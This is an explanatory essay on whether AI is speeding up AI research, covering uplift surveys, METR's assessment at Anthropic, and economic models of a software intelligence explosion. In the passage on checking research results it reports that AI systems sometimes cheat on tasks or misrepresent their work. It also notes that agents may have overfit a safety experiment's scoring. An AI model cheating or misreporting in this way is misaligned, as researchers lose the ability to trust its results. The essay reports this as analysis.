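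Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but they have not kept up with the technology. In early 2025 METR found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A later round showed some evidence of a speed-up. By then METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could no longer reliably measure working time for developers who ran several agents at once. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

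Thomas Kwa of METR, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), tried to work out what the extra code implies for a researcher's total output. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that output follows the formula

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work doesn't increase, the formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa concludes that all the standard economic models imply a more than twofold gain. However, he assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold, and the formula would give exactly twice the output.

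Other people at METR disagree with Kwa. One reply to his post describes a team that tests many more product ideas now that code takes little effort to write, but still finds good ones about as often as before. The same discussion considers a case in which other work is a strict bottleneck and takes half of each researcher's time. Even if code took no time to write, research output could then at most double, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the code adds little.

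A METR survey published in May 2026 asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes with AI, and value, meaning what the worker's team or managers would gain. Speed can overstate value when people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic describes the fixes as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

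### Work that AI does without people

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright of Anthropic (2026) used a stricter standard, estimating how much of the company's R&D work, across 378 task categories, AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A researcher who asks Claude for each piece of an experiment would raise the share of AI-written code but not this figure.

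Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent figure is lower. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so about 12% did not. The two companies' figures don't show which is further ahead, because Google DeepMind's covers code changes and the other covers R&D work in general.

Even at Anthropic, AI still mainly assists people. Staff told METR that assistance speeds up their research more than fully autonomous work does, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

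### Running experiments and choosing them

AI agents do best when somebody gives them a goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

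The most ambitious experiment that Anthropic describes gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

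share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the real gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

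Two people working 40 hours each would have had 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' 800, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in hours worked. The agents still have a real advantage, because their 800 hours cost $18,000, or only about $22 an hour. The more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the experiment better than the underlying problem. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

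Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report similar success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so an agent could try a method, see whether the failure became rarer, and try again.

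AI agents can fall short even on research tasks with a clear score. PostTrainBench tests how well agents can improve small language models through further training. Leading agents in early 2026 achieved gains of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams, according to *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. But they also cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

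The evidence on research taste is more mixed. Anthropic examined 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

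The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better. If researchers chose well nine times out of ten, the test would draw only on the remaining tenth, and a model could win most of those cases while doing much worse than people on the rest. Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgement.

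TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests a larger kind of choice, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for safety research. The score is how often it agrees with experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. In November Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to chance and one below it.

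A low score on TASTE shows disagreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work. *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models*, a 2025 study cited by Chan and colleagues, avoids this problem by testing predictions against results. In some situations, AI was better than human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. AI may therefore be better at predicting a measurable result than at judging whether a project is worth doing, although the expert labels in TASTE may also be a poor standard.

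### Speed of AI progress

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

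METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate was higher than the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier because it included newer, unreleased internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, but that this is hard to argue once the internal models are included.

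The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

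AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

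These figures may understate the effect on software. Overall progress comes from both software and training compute, and compute growth did not speed up. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double.

A new kind of model can also speed up progress even when AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR acknowledges that its estimate could be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, since the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

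Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts this but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. Anthropic's public risk report had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

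Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt reported that the lab attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The effect may have become noticeable only recently, but his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the trend measured by the lab's index.

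OpenAI's evidence suggests acceleration but doesn't directly measure AI's contribution. Its September report showed a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but more experiments need not bring proportionally more progress. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

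A loss that falls seven times faster is striking because standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. But models don't necessarily become useful seven times faster, since nobody knows exactly how loss converts into ability. The trend also doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI systems doing research rather than from new human ideas, better training data or more compute.

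### Why output grows faster than progress

Some of the gap comes from human review. Suppose a change to a program takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI cuts the writing time to nothing, the change still takes a day, so the process is only five times as fast. Better AI programmers can't improve on that unless review also gets faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

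After the eightfold rise in code, an engineer who used to spend an eighth of the week on review would need the whole week to read every line at the same pace. Anthropic must therefore be spending less human time on each line. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

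Research results also need checking, which may be harder than checking code because a badly designed experiment can produce a convincing graph, while a crash makes it obvious that a program is faulty. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so a researcher who receives ten times as many results can't trust them without checking. According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at deciding which results to trust.

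In the software industry, much of the extra output from AI can fail to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match either.

In AI research, the need for experiments widens the gap further. Under Kwa's formula, eight times as much code means 2.8 times the output per researcher. If research speed depends equally on labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then 2.8 times the labour with no extra compute raises speed by a factor of only 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7. Research speed could therefore less than double even when researchers produce eight times as much code. The equal weights are only an illustration, and METR's results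 are also consistent with a larger effect on software. In its note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

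## What happens when AI researchers build better AI researchers?

If AI does all of a company's research, every improvement in software also strengthens the workforce that looks for the next one. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, and they find a way to run each of them on half as many chips. The company can now run two million on the same hardware. If they instead halve the computation needed to train a model, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips and replace its million researchers with a million better ones.

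But research also gets harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI progress will accelerate only if the AI workforce improves faster than the problems get harder.

### The condition for acceleration

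Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research labour. As before, λ is the returns to parallel research. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a workforce of fixed size, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes twelve.

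Under full automation, the workforce grows with the software. If A measures how efficiently the chips run AI researchers, then E = kA, where k is the number of researchers the chips can run per unit of software quality. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ−β). This rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

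r = λ/β > 1.

Each doubling of software quality makes the next one 2^β times harder, but it also doubles the workforce, which makes research 2^λ times faster. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, shows which effect is stronger.

Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 12 months, and progress gradually slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, the next two doublings take about 4.2 and 3 months, and progress keeps accelerating as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits.

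### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

For their main example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the last.

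Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, and start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the series continued forever, it would total only about 19 months, so the equation predicts infinitely good software two months after the tenfold point. Nobody expects that, which is a reason to distrust the equation's predictions even for times well before the end of the series.

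The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes eight months, an older estimate for language models, the 17 months would become about 30.

### Why λ is hard to measure

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with the usual assumption, which Ord gives as a λ of at most 1. The historical data are poor evidence that researchers help each other that much.

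Economists can estimate r from steady growth, but not λ. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every 14 months and software quality doubles every 10 months. Software then doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is 1.4. A λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits this history exactly as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. To tell them apart, economists would need to see the workforce change suddenly and measure how much progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality and assumed it was constant.

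Davidson and Houlden (2025) address this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by treating r as the quantity the evidence bears on. So when they try a higher value for returns to parallel work, they raise β to match.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly depends heavily on λ. The table repeats Chan and colleagues' example with lower values of λ, keeping r at about 1.39.

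| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | 40 | 6 years |

Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6, though they admit that they know of no good evidence for any value. With that λ, the wait more than doubles. In the bottom row, software would have to improve about a trillionfold before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach its limits before then.

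### Estimates of r

The simplest evidence comes from comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast its output grows. Eth and Davidson collected rates of software progress in several fields. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. In machine translation, efficiency doubled every four to six months, though the data were rougher and covered shorter periods. Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. The evidence from computer algorithms in general is less encouraging, since nearly half of the types in one study had hardly improved in decades.

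Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended below it.

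They also tried a measure closer to the leading companies, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, compute was growing by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

That return is already slightly below 1, and it comes from adding staff and compute together. In a loop that runs on software alone, only labour grows. If labour contributes a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, every estimate has to fall by two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill note that this puts all of theirs below 1. Their highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

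Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, and adjusted it in five steps to reach a median of 1.2.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Training gains bring better researchers as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training also count | 4 |
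| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the median divided and multiplied by three, so it reflects their judgement rather than a statistical margin of error. The range implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

The fourth row depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute, while Ho and Whitfill's correction cuts it by two-thirds. With the larger cut, the final figure would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut partly by pointing out that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown, so growing compute may have contributed less to past progress than it seems. This argument has some force, but if those experiments matter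 most, a huge AI workforce would also run short of them.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs roughly tripled each year. Like Ho and Whitfill's 0.96, this figure covers labour and compute together.

| Estimate | Evidence on research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, by field | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across the three fields |
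| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | None given |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI with fixed compute | The same, counting only labour's share | 0.3 | None given |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer-vision researchers, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and chips at AI companies | 1 | None given |

Davidson and Houlden's r already includes a deduction for fixed compute, unlike the figures from paper counts. If one accepts the adjustments, an r of 1.2 from their method is therefore much stronger evidence of an accelerating loop than an r of 1.2 from paper counts.

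### What could bias the estimates

The most serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little. An analyst who credits those gains to researchers alone will overestimate r for a company whose compute has stopped growing.

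Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, and after that they have no effect until the company gets more chips. Davidson and Houlden address this problem by adjusting for hardware scale. They reduced r by the ratio between two estimates of how long efficiency takes to double in image recognition, which were nine months in general and 16 months at a fixed level of performance.

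Counting papers or authors could bias r in either direction. The transformer uses "residual connections", which language researchers borrowed largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind it, but counting every computer-vision paper would include much irrelevant work. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort was growing. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including academics would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

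Most estimates also measure how much computation it takes to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Davidson and Houlden convert between the two by assuming that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of the number of AI researchers. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of differences in human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If a doubling of training efficiency were equivalent to only one doubling of researchers, their final estimate would be 0.6 instead of 1.2.

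### The first jump in speed

The 17-month example starts at today's pace, as if switching to AI researchers brought no immediate gain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that gain separately, using the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. They compare several estimates of how much faster software would then improve.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
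|---|---|
| The five interviewees' guesses about the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers' guesses about separate effects, combined | 28 times |
| Survey on how much researchers would slow down with less compute | 21 times |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of a superhuman coder, perhaps slightly less able | 5 times |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of a more able superhuman researcher | 417 times |
| Simple economic model | 15 times |

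The economic model gives equal weight to labour and compute, and uses a λ of 0.6 to account for researchers duplicating each other's work. Having 30 times as many researchers therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because the duplication penalty doesn't apply to speed. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast.

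Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times the 2020 to 2024 pace, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easier improvements. METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving at about twice that pace by October 2026, so part of the eightfold gain may have happened before full automation.

Even if r is below 1, which means the loop is fading by the economists' definition, a large initial speed-up could still produce dramatic change. Suppose r is 0.8, software used to double every three months, and automation makes it improve eight times as fast. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption about parallel work, each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last. After a year, progress has slowed to about three times its old pace, but software has doubled 19 times, which would have taken nearly five years before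 automation.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different starting values. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of total AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT. They attribute half of past progress to software and half to compute, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

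In their simulations, r falls as software approaches the best that anyone could write for the available hardware. They guess that training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. The first two to six would make AI as efficient at learning as a person is over a lifetime, and the rest would take it further. They call this range a massive remaining uncertainty. It strongly affects the results, because a low limit would end the acceleration early even if r started well above 1.

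### The time between generations

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers better. In practice, a company usually has to train and test a new model before its AI researchers benefit. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete the loop once.

In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. The company could shorten the run by using some of its software gains to train an equally good model faster, instead of a better model in the same time. Davidson and Houlden assume that each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. Applied to Chan and colleagues' figures, this raises the time needed to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23. The same assumption changed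 Davidson and Houlden's own results by at most about two percentage points.

Ord doubts that companies can keep shortening the loop indefinitely. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985. If AI researchers design faster chips and each generation of chips doubles the researchers' speed, the first generation might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years. But if every generation took at least a month, at most 48 would fit, and the AI's capabilities would still be finite at the end, however much each generation improved them.

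The size of the improvements matters surprisingly little to whether progress can become infinite by a particular date. If the time taken by the nth generation is proportional to 1/n, infinitely many generations would take forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. Even enormous improvements in each generation would not then produce infinite progress by any date. If the time shrinks only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, the sum has a limit, so infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time. Even tiny improvements would then produce infinite progress, as long as they added up without bound.

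Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training, takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into fast exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He also suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

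A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress but still allows very rapid progress. If each generation took a month and made software four times as good, software would improve about 17 million-fold in a year. That is more than the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the total improvement still possible. A six-month minimum would limit progress much more, to two generations and a 16-fold improvement in a year.

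### Is the loop already strong enough?

The condition r > 1 applies to a company that has automated all of its research, which no company has done. Cunningham and colleagues ask more generally whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as the point when AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. A company whose progress speeds up while it is buying more chips may not have reached this point. Even a company with fully automated research won't reach it if ideas get harder to find too quickly.

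They chose the term because people use "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. In a note on the paper, METR explains that some people use the phrase whenever a model's abilities feed back into its own improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research effort) × (rise in effort from better AI) × (rise in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

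The first quantity is r. If AI does all the research and the workforce grows in step with software, the other two multiply to 1, and the condition becomes r > 1. People still do much of the work, so a better model raises total research effort by less than it would if AI did all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to offset the growing difficulty of progress, or rise by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise the company's research effort by about 15%.

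The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026, the gain is about 9% per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would therefore raise research effort by nearly 50%, less than the 100% needed.

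Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its conclusion is less secure than the gap between the estimated gain of 9% and the threshold of 15% suggests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate by Ho that all software improvements combined bring a tenfold gain a year. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. However, the actual gain may be smaller than 9%, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and an engineer's productivity is only one part of research effort.

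The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point. Anthropic's informal October polls suggested that the gain had doubled in a few months. That doubling would meet the original threshold of 15% per point only if the models had gained fewer than about five points in that time. The polls are too weak to settle the question, but the same comparison with better data could.

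Even if AI progress passed the threshold, it could fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would be fast at first, but even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

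Other feedback loops could make up for a weak software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help design better chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Growth could therefore still explode if r for software is below 1, but it would take longer, because loops that run through factories and investment are much slower than those that need only new code.

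## What if some research tasks still need people?

If people still have to do some research tasks, those tasks can limit the speed of AI progress no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. Human review limits AI programmers in the same way. If AI instantly does all but ten hours of a 100-hour project, research goes only ten times as fast. If AI then learned to do half of those ten hours of work, research would go 20 times as fast.

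The Baumol effect is named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players for as long as the piece lasts, while factories need fewer and fewer workers for the same output. Live music therefore keeps getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several economic models that apply the idea to research. In one of them, from 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that automating research could in principle make growth infinite, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep it bounded.

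### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli asks how quickly the human share of research has to shrink for AI progress to accelerate. His model uses the two quantities introduced earlier. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output on those tasks per unit of compute. Efficiency multiplied by the compute that runs AI researchers gives X, the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers. That compute and L, the number of human researchers, both stay fixed.

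People can do any task, and the company assigns people and AI so as to get the most research done. As long as AI labour is plentiful, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and total research is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This is the CES formula again, with weights that depend on how many tasks AI can do. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements, and his central value is 0.61. If AI labour is too scarce to fill its share of the tasks, people help with those too, and total research is L + X.

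With unlimited AI labour, the first term in the brackets disappears. Compared with what the human staff could do alone, the most research the company can do is then

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.61, halving the human share of tasks raises this ceiling about sixfold. The table compares the ceiling with what a company could do if its AI labour were 1,000 times or ten times its human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour | AI labour 1,000 times the staff | AI labour ten times the staff |
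|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 5.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 210 times | 11 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times | 960 times | 11 times |

If AI can do 50% of research tasks, even 1,000 AI researchers for every person can't make research six times as fast. If it can do 99%, the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research speed hardly matters, because no company would have enough AI labour to get near it.

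The ceiling at 90% is 370. It was only ten in the 100-hour project because that project allowed no substitution between tasks (σ = 0). Where tasks can substitute for each other, a company short of human judgement about which experiments to run might make up for it by having AI plan and analyse many more of them.

### Why both have to improve

If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, research levels off near the ceiling. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In the last column of the table, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing because the company already gets the full output of its people and its AI. Progress then slows as ideas keep getting harder to find.

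Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions. In his model, software improves according to the equation from the previous section, with R as the research effort. Suppose that a 1% improvement in the technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1, and

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This is r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. If either figure is below 1, each doubling of research effort eventually yields too little to produce the next one, however high the other figure is.

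In this model, an explosion requires the human share of tasks to keep shrinking fast enough, but that share never reaches zero. Full automation, which Aghion and colleagues had emphasised as the condition, is therefore unnecessary.

### From task length to automation

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers what AI can do from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.

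He then needs to know how much research time goes into tasks of each length. He assumes that for long tasks this follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours that belongs to tasks longer than T is proportional to

T^(−k).

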